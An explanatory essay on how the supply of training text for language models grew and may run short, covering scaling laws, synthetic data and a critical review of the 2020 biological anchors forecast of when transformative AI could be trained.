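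In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules and hundreds of person-years of work. By the late 2010s it held around 25 million rules and facts, roughly a hundred times his estimate, and had taken more than a thousand person-years. The later count includes simple facts as well as rules, so the true overrun may be smaller. Cyc found some commercial and government customers, but it never became able to acquire most of its knowledge by reading on its own.

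Lenat was right that the text of the time was not enough. A trigram model trained on 583 million words did not capture the fact that dead people stay dead, and in 1993 nobody could have shown that a better model would learn it from text. But it was much easier to get more text than more common sense written in formal logic. Reporters, lawyers and office workers produced computer-readable text every day in their ordinary work, and the web would soon add far more. Almost nobody wrote common sense in formal logic except the people Lenat paid.

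## The web as training data, and how much text is left

In 1993 a researcher who wanted hundreds of millions of words still had to get most of them from publishers and governments, often on tape. The web soon changed that. In 1999 Church wrote in *What's Happened Since the First SIGDAT Meeting?* that everyone now had access to the web, and that researchers routinely ran experiments on many gigabytes of text, with some working with terabytes.

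Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, found that most of the world's stored information had been digital since the early 2000s, and that 94 percent was digital by 2007. Their 2012 paper, *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, revised some of the figures and put the total stored at 2.6 exabytes (2.6 × 10^18 bytes) in 1986 and 309 exabytes in 2007, growth of about 25 percent a year. These totals cover everything from books and vinyl records to hard disks and include every copy of the same film or song, so they are a poor guide to how much distinct text existed.

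Text takes up very little of that space. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a training set of 33 trillion tokens, one of the larger ones any developer has described. At four bytes a token, it would fill about 130 terabytes, a twenty-thousandth of what the world could store in 1986. At the disk prices given earlier, storing it would have cost $1.3 billion in 1990, $13 million in 1997 and $130,000 in 2004. A well-funded laboratory could have bought the disks by the early 2000s, but it might not have found enough text to fill them.

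### A billion words instead of a million

Researchers were slow to use even the text they could find. Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, observed that hundreds of billions of words were online, yet most of their colleagues still trained and compared programs on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill worked at Microsoft and wanted a better grammar checker. Before working on cleverer methods, they decided to see how existing ones performed with far more training text.

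Banko and Brill tested how well programs choose between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than". The program is given a sentence with the word blanked out and has to fill it in. Any well-edited text supplies the right answers without hand labelling, because the author has already chosen the word. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times as much as anyone had used on the problem. They trained four learning methods on larger and larger portions of it and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

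Accuracy, averaged over ten sets of words, rose with each tenfold increase in text up to a billion words. None of the four methods was close to its limit at a million words, so a comparison at that size was a poor guide to which would be best with more text. Between a million and a billion words, the error rate fell from 3.8 to 1.2 percent for "then" and "than", and from 18.2 to 9.8 percent for "among" and "between". Letting several methods vote, a popular technique, helped on small corpora but reduced accuracy on the largest ones.

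Banko and Brill proposed that the field put more effort into building large training collections and less into comparing methods on small ones. Their results support this, although with data alone it took a thousand times as much text to remove only about half of the errors with "among" and "between".

Eight years later, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, three researchers at Google, argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that a simple model usually beats a more sophisticated one if it has much more data to learn from. In 2006, Google had released word counts from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, but it was a million times the size of the Brown Corpus, and they thought its size outweighed its faults. They also described a program that filled holes in pictures with pieces of other photographs. It did badly with thousands of photographs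 to draw on and quite well with millions, using the same algorithm.

Halevy and colleagues also explained why speech recognition and translation had advanced faster than tasks that look easier. People transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes, which leaves huge numbers of worked examples. Knowledge written in formal logic was scarce by comparison, as Lenat had found with Cyc, and one project had spent $10,000 a page encoding a chemistry textbook.

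"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" was right about data, but some of its advice about method now looks wrong. It recommended storing and counting sequences of words, and warned that abstract representations without counterparts in language are hard to learn and tend to lose information. Modern language models depend on such representations. Counts from a trillion words had not produced a program that could hold a conversation, and the article conceded that the data could support a complete model for certain tasks "if only we knew how to extract the ...".

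### Training sets since GPT-2

Like Banko and Brill's programs, a modern language model learns from answers already in the text, but it does so for every word. It predicts each next token and adjusts its parameters according to what the author actually wrote, so almost any text can be used for training.

The table combines figures from Epoch AI's list of models and developers' own reports. The number of active parameters is in parentheses where it differs from the total.

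| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens of training text | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | About 11 billion | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2-70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Llama 3-70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 210 |
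| Llama 3.1-405B | 2024 | 405 billion | 16 trillion | 40 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 150 (1,600) |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 16 (480) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | 33 trillion | 21 (670) |

From GPT-2 to Qwen3, the amount of training text grew more than 3,000-fold in six years, or about 3.7-fold a year. The figures don't all use the same unit. Epoch AI's list gives some datasets in words, such as 9 trillion for DBRX, whose developer counted 12 trillion tokens. For GPT-3, it gives 370 billion words, or about 500 billion tokens. The 300 billion in the table is the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on, calculated from its training compute. Tokens also vary in length. The Motif 3 model was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but according to *Motif 3* (2026), the same text would make more than 15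 trillion in other developers' systems, because Motif's tokens can span several words.

The leading American laboratories don't disclose the training sets of their best models. Epoch AI lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it appears to have inferred that number from estimated compute.

The size of the early web limits how soon anyone could have trained such models. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that the web of 2000 had 2.1 billion pages and 21 terabytes. More recent page files are 10 to 20 times as large as the text they contain. If that was also true in 2000, the web had one or two terabytes of text, or 200 to 400 billion words, which agrees with Banko and Brill's "hundreds of billions". After removing duplicates and junk, a developer would have had plenty for GPT-2 but probably too little for GPT-3. Pages in 2000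 contained less code than later ones, so the web may have had somewhat more text than this.

### The Chinchilla result

GPT-3 and Gopher had more parameters than earlier models but read only one or two tokens for each. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, led by Jordan Hoffmann, showed that this was a poor use of computing power. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the models' prediction error:

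error = E + A / parameters^a + B / tokens^b

E is the error that no model can avoid, since nobody's writing is completely predictable. The second term is the error added by having too few parameters, and the third is the error added by training on too little text. The exponents a and b were similar, so the way to reduce the error with the least compute is to increase parameters and text together. The best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter.

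Gopher's training compute, 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, serves as an example. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, and at the best balance the number of parameters is a twentieth of the number of tokens, so:

tokens = √(6.3 × 10^23 × 20 / 6) = 1.45 trillion

parameters = 1.45 trillion / 20 = 72 billion

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on about a fifth as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on most tests with slightly less training compute, and it took about a quarter of the compute to run.

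The result made text more valuable. Under this rule, a developer with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the text.

Later developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because that rule minimizes only the cost of training, not the cost of running the model afterwards. With Chinchilla's compute, a developer could train a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens. It would perform somewhat worse but cost a tenth as much to run, which is worthwhile if millions of people will use it. Villalobos and colleagues call this overtraining by a factor of 100, since the ratio of tokens to parameters is 100 times Chinchilla's, although the model needs only ten times as much text. By the same measure, Llama 3-70B was overtrained about tenfold. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 3.7-billion-parameter model trained on 22 trillion tokens, which is about 6,000 per parameter, or 300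 times Chinchilla's ratio.

DeepMind derived the Chinchilla rule from models that use all their parameters for every token, so it is unclear which parameters to count for models that use only some of them at a time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of training tokens to parameters is almost exactly Chinchilla's if all parameters are counted, and more than 30 times that if only active ones are.

### How much text there is

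Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the remaining supply in 2022 and rebuilt the estimate in 2024. The later version starts from Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, so:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes / 4 bytes per token = 440 trillion tokens

All three inputs are uncertain, especially the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. A simulation that varies all three gives a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

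*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) adjusts its estimate of the text on the web for quality and for repetition. Experiments on filtering suggested that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. That leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. Other experiments suggested that training on the same text repeatedly could have the same effect as having three to fifteen times as much text. The paper lowers the upper figure to five because later passes add so little. Its final estimate is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure counts each useful token several times, though people often quote it as the amount of text in existence. The amount of distinct usable text is probably nearer 100 trillion.

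They estimated demand by averaging two projections. One assumed that training sets would keep growing 2.4-fold a year, as they had since 2010. The other started from forecasts of training compute and used the Chinchilla rule to work out how much data that compute would call for. In the median estimate, demand caught up with supply in 2028, with an 80 percent chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032. The date moved to 2027 if developers overtrained fivefold, and to 2025 if they overtrained a hundredfold.

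The date when text runs out depends only weakly on the size of the stock. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, it rises tenfold in 2.6 years, so moving from the low end of the range, 100 trillion tokens, to the high end, 1,000 trillion, delays the date by less than three years. Private messages and closed social networks could bring the raw total to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half. They also doubt that developers could use most of this text, because of privacy law and rival companies' ownership. Paying people to write would not help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

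Estimates of how much text is left have depended more on what counts as usable than on the size of the web. In 2022 the same researchers predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They assumed that half of any good training set must come from books, papers and other edited sources, which gave a stock of only 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages work better than edited collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. They also found that models can be trained on the same text more than once with little loss, which raised it by another factor of two to five. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire 2022 estimate.

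People still cite the 2024 figures. According to The Living Library, Stanford's AI Index repeats the range of 2026 to 2032. That period has only just begun, and published training-set sizes are below the projected demand. At 2.4-fold growth a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, training sets would have reached 36 trillion in 2025, which is what Qwen3 used, and 86 trillion in 2026. DeepSeek-V4 used 33 trillion. Either developers are finding it hard to get more good text, or they now get more from spending their compute in other ways. Figures from the laboratories with the most compute could show which explanation is right, but those laboratories don't publish them.

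Developers who run out of new text could still improve their models for a while by adding parameters, which reduces the second term in the Chinchilla formula. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the gains could equal those from as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. The gains would then end, because adding parameters does not reduce the third term, which depends on the amount of text.

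### Stretching the supply

Outside the major languages, the supply of text already limits training. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a model that works mainly in Tamil, whose developers spent more time assembling text than training the model. They recovered text from scanned and badly encoded books and removed duplicates, which left 39 billion distinct tokens, and they repeated some of these to reach 50 billion. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) covers models trained only on Polish from before 1918, a supply that new writing can't add to. The corpus has 3.1 billion words, which is almost exactly Chinchilla's ratio for a model of 349 million parameters. The model of that size was trained on the whole corpus twice. The larger models in the series also had to be trained on repeated text, with fewer distinct tokens per parameter.

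Training on the same text repeatedly works well up to a point. In the experiments that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, repetition could make up for losing as much as three quarters of the text, with the remaining quarter used four times.

Developers with access to the whole web are also going back to pages they used to throw away. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a filter, trained partly on Wikipedia entries, that picks out rare facts from medium- and low-quality pages. The Korean company SKT uses a model that can read page layouts to extract text from PDFs, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Other developers pay for access to text, and DeepSeek lists licensed third-party data as one of the two sources of text for V4, alongside the public internet.

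A model can also learn without new text by practicing on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens and then improved by reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. If the task is to write a program, the computer can run it and reward the model if the program works. The new information comes from the test, so the supply depends on computing power and the number of good tasks rather than on how much people have written. AlphaZero learned board games this way, entirely from games against itself.

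### Text written by models

The largest new source is text that models generate. About 10 trillion of the tokens used to train the K2-Horizon models are generated, including problem solutions with their reasoning written out. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a recipe that uses only generated data.

A model tends to produce common phrases and ideas a little too often and rare ones not often enough. If a second model learns from its output, and a third from the second's, the rare material gradually disappears and the text becomes uniform. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened, and others in which adding generated text helped less and less, or even did harm. Because of this risk, DeepSeek filters mass-produced text out of the web pages it collects. The Tamil developers found that machine-translated instructions had made an earlier model worse, so they used only 1.5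 billion of the 8.8 billion translated tokens available.

Banko and Brill had already run into a version of this problem in 2001. They trained ten programs on a million correctly labeled words, had them label more text, and kept only the cases on which all ten agreed. With 100 million words of this text, accuracy at choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent, but with 500 million it fell to 95.9. When they used a single program and kept all its labels, accuracy at 500 million words fell to 76 percent. Training on a billion words of text, with the word its writer had used as the correct answer in each case, gave 98.8 percent.

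The evidence for training on generated text is strongest where something other than the model checks the output. AlphaGeometry, a program that proves theorems in geometry, learned from generated problems alone. In experiments, mixing generated text with human text also prevents much of the damage. K2-Horizon's developers, however, left most of their generated text unchecked. They did not compare the mathematics with known answers or run the code, since strict checking would have discarded a lot of text and made the rest less varied. They considered keeping the text varied the main difficulty, because at this scale generated text easily falls into a few repeated patterns.

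Developers train models on trillions of generated tokens, which is good evidence that such text need not ruin a model, but weaker evidence that it can replace human writing. SKT, for example, generated some of its text with open models stronger than its own. Those models had learned from human text, so SKT was partly obtaining a condensed version of that text. A developer that already has the strongest model has no better one to copy from, and needs checks, experiments or new human writing to add anything its model hasn't already learned.

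### The words a person needs

People learn from far less language. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) quotes an estimate that an average college-age student has encountered about 350 million words. At 0.8 words per token, DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens are about 26 trillion words, or 75,000 times as many. IBM's collection of 583 million words in 1992 was already larger than the student's total.

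BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a number of words closer to what a child encounters. Entrants could train on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category, much of it transcribed speech and children's books. In the first round, the best entry used an improved version of BERT, a Google model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. It outscored models trained on trillions of words on the organizers' tests, which covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on easy text before harder text, but this helped little.

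A model can therefore learn grammar from much less text than developers of large models use. Factual knowledge takes more, because no method can extract a fact from a corpus that doesn't contain it, and 100 million words leave out most of the facts a large model can reproduce. But a student who has read or heard 350 million words can also learn to program, follow a proof or argue a case, and no BabyLM model comes close to that. At least for these abilities, the need for trillions of tokens comes from current training methods rather than from intelligence in general.

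*The Holistic Storage* warns that comparing word counts for people and models may be misleading, because people also learn from the setting in which they meet language, while a model sees only the text. A child can see the dog a parent is talking about, and gets an answer when speaking. But sight can't be essential, because blind children also learn to talk and reason.

Another objection is that evolution did much of the learning in advance. The human genome, at a few billion bits, is less than a hundred-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4's training text, so it cannot contain nearly as much knowledge. It could still contain a very good way of learning, which evolution found through hundreds of millions of years of trial and error. In that case people need so little text because they start with a better method, and word counts leave out the trial and error that produced it.

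## The 2020 biological anchors forecast and its record

Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind, and in 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train one and when somebody could afford it. Cotra was a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker behind Carlsmith's brain estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the foundation had $20 billion and asked her when human-level AI would arrive.

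Cotra's report is the most detailed forecast of this kind. She released it as a draft, and in her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she described its numbers as "very much in flux". Even so, the report's median date of about 2050 became a standard reference in debates about when advanced AI would arrive.

Cotra forecast when a developer could train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then the year in which a developer could pay for that compute.

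### Six guesses at the training compute

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra took the brain as proof that one was possible and asked how much computing had gone into "training" it. She considered six answers, which she called biological anchors. The table gives the weights and medians from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of the report.

| Anchor | What would have to be computed | Weight | Median FLOP |
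|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10^28 |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network, with 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience per lesson | 15% | 10^32 |
| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with years per lesson | 10% | 10^33 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | As for the short horizon, with 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 30% | 3 × 10^34 |
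| Neural network, long horizon | As for the short horizon, with 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 20% | 10^37 |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10% | 10^41 |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Thirty-two years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s, the level Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, performs about 10^24 FLOP in that time. Training Google's PaLM model in 2022 took more than twice that, and PaLM was not transformative AI. Cotra had expected the raw figure to be too low, because human-designed machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Epoch AI's summary starts from about 10^27 FLOP, which presumably allows for this, and Cotra settled on 10^28.

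For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. Alexander later gave this anchor as 10^45 FLOP instead of 10^41. The difference hardly affects the median date, because both numbers are far above the middle of her distribution.

The three neural network anchors have 65 percent of the weight. They assume that the model does about as much computing as the brain in each "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The number of parameters then follows from the ratio of parameters to computing in existing networks, and the number of training examples follows from the number of parameters:

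training compute = FLOP per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example

The last factor, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that judges whether a sentence is true can find out after one sentence, while a model learning to run a company might have to wait months. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty, and her estimates span a factor of a billion. Even the short-horizon anchor's 10^32 FLOP, at 10^15 FLOP per subjective second, amounts to about three billion years of experience.

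When the anchors' weights are added from the lowest median upward, the total reaches one half within the medium-horizon anchor, near 10^35 FLOP. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took somewhat more than 10^23 FLOP to train, about twelve orders of magnitude less.

### How the gap became a date

Cotra expected three trends to close the gap. Her inputs come from Epoch AI's summary and from Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which quotes the report at length:

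- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double about every two years until it came to 1 percent of the largest country's economic output.
- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three and a half years, up to a limit that varied by anchor.

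She derived the spending figure by working backward from 2040, when she thought a leading company could spend $100 billion on one final training run. She based the cap on the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

Effective compute is the computation a developer can buy multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If the price of computation and the computation algorithms need for a given task each halve every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.32 × 1.32 × 1.41, or about 2.5, each year. At that rate, it grows by twelve orders of magnitude in 30 years, from 2020 to 2050.

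This shortcut leaves out the faster growth in spending that Cotra expected before 2025 and the limits she expected later. The full model gave a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, which she rounded to 2050, with an 8 percent chance by 2030 and 78 percent by 2100. In August 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

In a 2022 tournament, about thirty superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, answered questions similar to Cotra's and predicted slower trends. They expected the price of computing to halve every 4.1 years and spending to double every 8.4 years. With these numbers, her model gives a median date of about 2090. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which Epoch AI's estimates exceeded by 2023. They were closer than Cotra on algorithms, although their question covered only image classifiers.

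### Spending, chips and longer runs

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 2026. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold. These multiply to 5.2, which accounts for all of the growth.

Developers have also run their chips for longer, but the 3.5-fold annual rise in cost already includes this. If runs lengthened 1.53-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's earlier breakdown, the remaining rise of about 2.3-fold a year came from using more chips or more expensive ones.

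Cotra was nearly right about prices. She expected someone to spend at least $20 million on a training run by the end of 2020 and $1 billion on one by 2025, so spending would grow two to three times a year. Her forecast of the boom was good, though a little low. She then expected growth to slow to about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI's trend shows no sign of this yet.

### 22 years or 12

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) reviews the forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison of a later version of the model with Epoch AI's data. By Alexander's account, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Computation itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times.

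This account uses 3.6 for both the measured growth in computation and the total growth that the forecasters expected. The second use may be a mistake, because Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, and Crox also gives 2.5 for the later version. The table shows how long it takes to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at each rate.

| Growth in effective compute | Factor per year | Years to cross the gap |
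|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs after 2025 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Expected growth, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 22 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 3-fold instead of 1.3-fold | 8.3 | 13 |
| Measured growth, according to Alexander | 10.7 | 12 |
| Measured growth, with training compute at 5-fold | 15 | 10 |

A developer who needed 22 years at the expected rate would need 12 at the measured rate. Alexander argued that correcting the algorithmic figure alone would have brought the forecast very close. On these numbers he was right, since that correction removes nine of the ten years' difference. His argument is weaker if the expected rate was really 2.5-fold, because algorithms then explain somewhat over half of the error, measured in orders of magnitude a year, and faster growth in computation explains the rest. Only 2.5-fold growth fits Cotra's published median, as 3.6-fold growth would have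 put the median in the early 2040s.

### Why the algorithmic figure was so low

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had trained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency per year.

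Cotra then lowered this rate because researchers could tune their programs directly to a narrow test such as image classification, but couldn't do that for a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. This was reasonable, and she acknowledged that others might raise the rate instead. Her adjustment accounts for about 30 percent of the gap between 1.3 and 3, again in orders of magnitude. The other 70 percent comes from the rate she started with, because the classifiers had improved only 1.7-fold a year.

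| What the estimate covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption for a transformative model | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, image classifiers, 2024 to 2030 | 1.5 |
| Hernandez and Brown, matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 |
| Software for a standard set of planning problems, 1996 to 2017 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, published in December 2022 | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's comparison | 3.0 |

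Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and researchers had already made the obvious savings on it. In his view, methods improve faster at the frontier, where much remains to be found. He cites later research in which the measured speed of progress varied about tenfold with the difficulty of the task.

More recent estimates for language models are mostly around three to four times a year for general ability. Estimates for mathematics and programming appear to exceed ten times a year, but they come from small samples. Some critics think Epoch AI's figure is too high because its method may not distinguish making existing models cheaper from making larger models better. Crox's most cautious scenario therefore uses 1.5 times a year.

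There is also evidence that the gain depends on the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, outperforms older networks at large sizes but does worse than some of them at small ones, so no single multiplier can describe the improvement. Suppose a new design saves a factor of 3 on a small run and 30 on a large one. A developer who moves from small runs to large ones then gains another factor of ten from algorithms without any new invention.

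If many improvements work this way, studies that train small models understate the progress at the frontier. Computation and algorithms would also not be independent, although Cotra multiplies them as if they were. Part of the measured threefold gain would come from the growth in training runs, and that part would shrink when the growth slowed.

### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra's model has no term for AI that helps build better AI. Tom Davidson added one in a report that Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He estimated that a model able to do all cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as a model able to do 20 percent of them. Effective compute would take ten years to grow that much at 2.5-fold a year, and four years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's model shortens this time further, because AI that can do part of the research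 speeds up the remaining progress. According to Alexander, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, but leaves out that Crox also lowered the compute required from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. In Crox's calculation, faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower compute requirement accounted for the rest of the change. Crox got the lower figure by assuming that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, then extrapolating to 100 percent. Crox admitted that the starting percentage was hard to support with data.

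This result matches current expectations, but that is weaker evidence for Cotra's method than it appears, because Crox replaced her anchors with a judgment about existing AI systems. The date of 2030 depends on that judgment about as much as on the measured trends.

People disagree about which omission made the forecast date too late. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, complained that Open Philanthropy had let Cotra's date influence its funding (*Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*). One respondent defended the method as flawed but better than the alternatives, and blamed the late date mainly on the fact that it left out AI's effect on the speed of research. Alexander's explanation fits the record up to early 2026 better. By his account, AI had barely begun to accelerate research by then, and effective compute had already grown much faster than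 Cotra expected. AI's effect on research could still matter more in the years that remain.

### Does the brain constrain how engineers build AI?

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a series of imaginary conversations that begins with Moravec. He argued that the date of AGI depends on the computing power available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph, but they know almost nothing about how much a mind takes, and ignorance of any one of the three is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

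He was confident that people who understood intelligence could build a mind that needs fewer operations than the brain uses. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do more efficiently in sequence. He also pointed out that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computing. This only weakly supports his claim, because a brain can waste energy without wasting operations.

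On this view, the number of operations in a brain, or in all of evolution, is a poor guide to what engineers will need. Yudkowsky expected engineers to reach human-level AI by a route that Cotra's parameters did not describe. He also noted that her date fit an old joke among forecasters that strong AI is always thirty years away.

Cotra had partly answered this in the report. Her model describes one expensive route, which is to train a very large network with the methods of 2020. If that route would work, somebody will have taken it or found a cheaper one by the time it is affordable. The model's date is therefore a soft upper limit, since a better method would only make the actual date earlier.

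The answer depends on the expensive route working, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Models have since improved enormously with networks of the same general type, which counts strongly against his guess. But developers also changed the designs and the training, so nobody has run the exact experiment he had in mind.

Treating the forecast as an upper limit also makes it harder to refute. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, a forecast of 2052 will be correct as an upper limit but 22 years late as a median. Cotra presented her figures as rough central estimates, so it is fairer to judge the forecast as a median. According to Alexander, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive as early as today's median forecast.

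Yudkowsky expected an earlier date than Cotra did, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than she thought or researchers would find something better in the meantime. Alexander gives him credit for this reasoning, but thinks the first possibility is coming true, and the report was about deep learning.

### A large model with a few numbers in control

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the report was an elaborate restatement of its assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford any amount of training, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander replied that the model does more than repeat this assumption, since it calculates when each amount becomes affordable. He added that AI now seems likely to arrive before chips stop improving, so the assumption may never be tested.

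Nostalgebraist also remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the most useful criticism of the report. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who also expected faster algorithmic progress, pointed out that Cotra had given the compute requirement a very wide range but treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed numbers. If she had given them ranges too, the model would have given an early date a higher probability and shown that the estimate of algorithmic progress was worth checking.

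Alexander concluded that most of Cotra's method had worked, because progress had been smooth and had tracked the amount of computation used. A critic replied on LessWrong in February 2026 that Alexander had overlooked the largest change since 2020, the discovery that models give much better answers when they compute for longer before replying. GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. The critic considered longer computation before replying to be the kind of new method that Yudkowsky had said would disrupt the calculation.

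Alexander had considered this change and judged it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities partly supports the critic. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. A forecast based only on training compute cannot account for such a jump. But longer answers cost more to produce, and at some point hiring a person becomes cheaper, so gains from this method may slow.

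The critic also attacked the averaging of anchors. If five rough guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, their errors partly cancel when the guesses are multiplied, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about five. The errors cancel this way only if every guess is roughly right. Alexander had pointed out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, leaving the more plausible ones in the middle. The critic saw the inclusion of an anchor based almost entirely on nematodes as a reason to distrust the judgment behind the others.

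### The number nobody has measured

Alexander's review tests Cotra's growth rates but cannot test her estimated requirement of 10^35 FLOP, because by late 2026 no model had changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that her distribution for the requirement spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and argued that it should therefore do little to reduce anyone's uncertainty. The table shows when effective compute would reach each anchor's median, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

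| Anchor | At 2.5-fold growth | At 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2055 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

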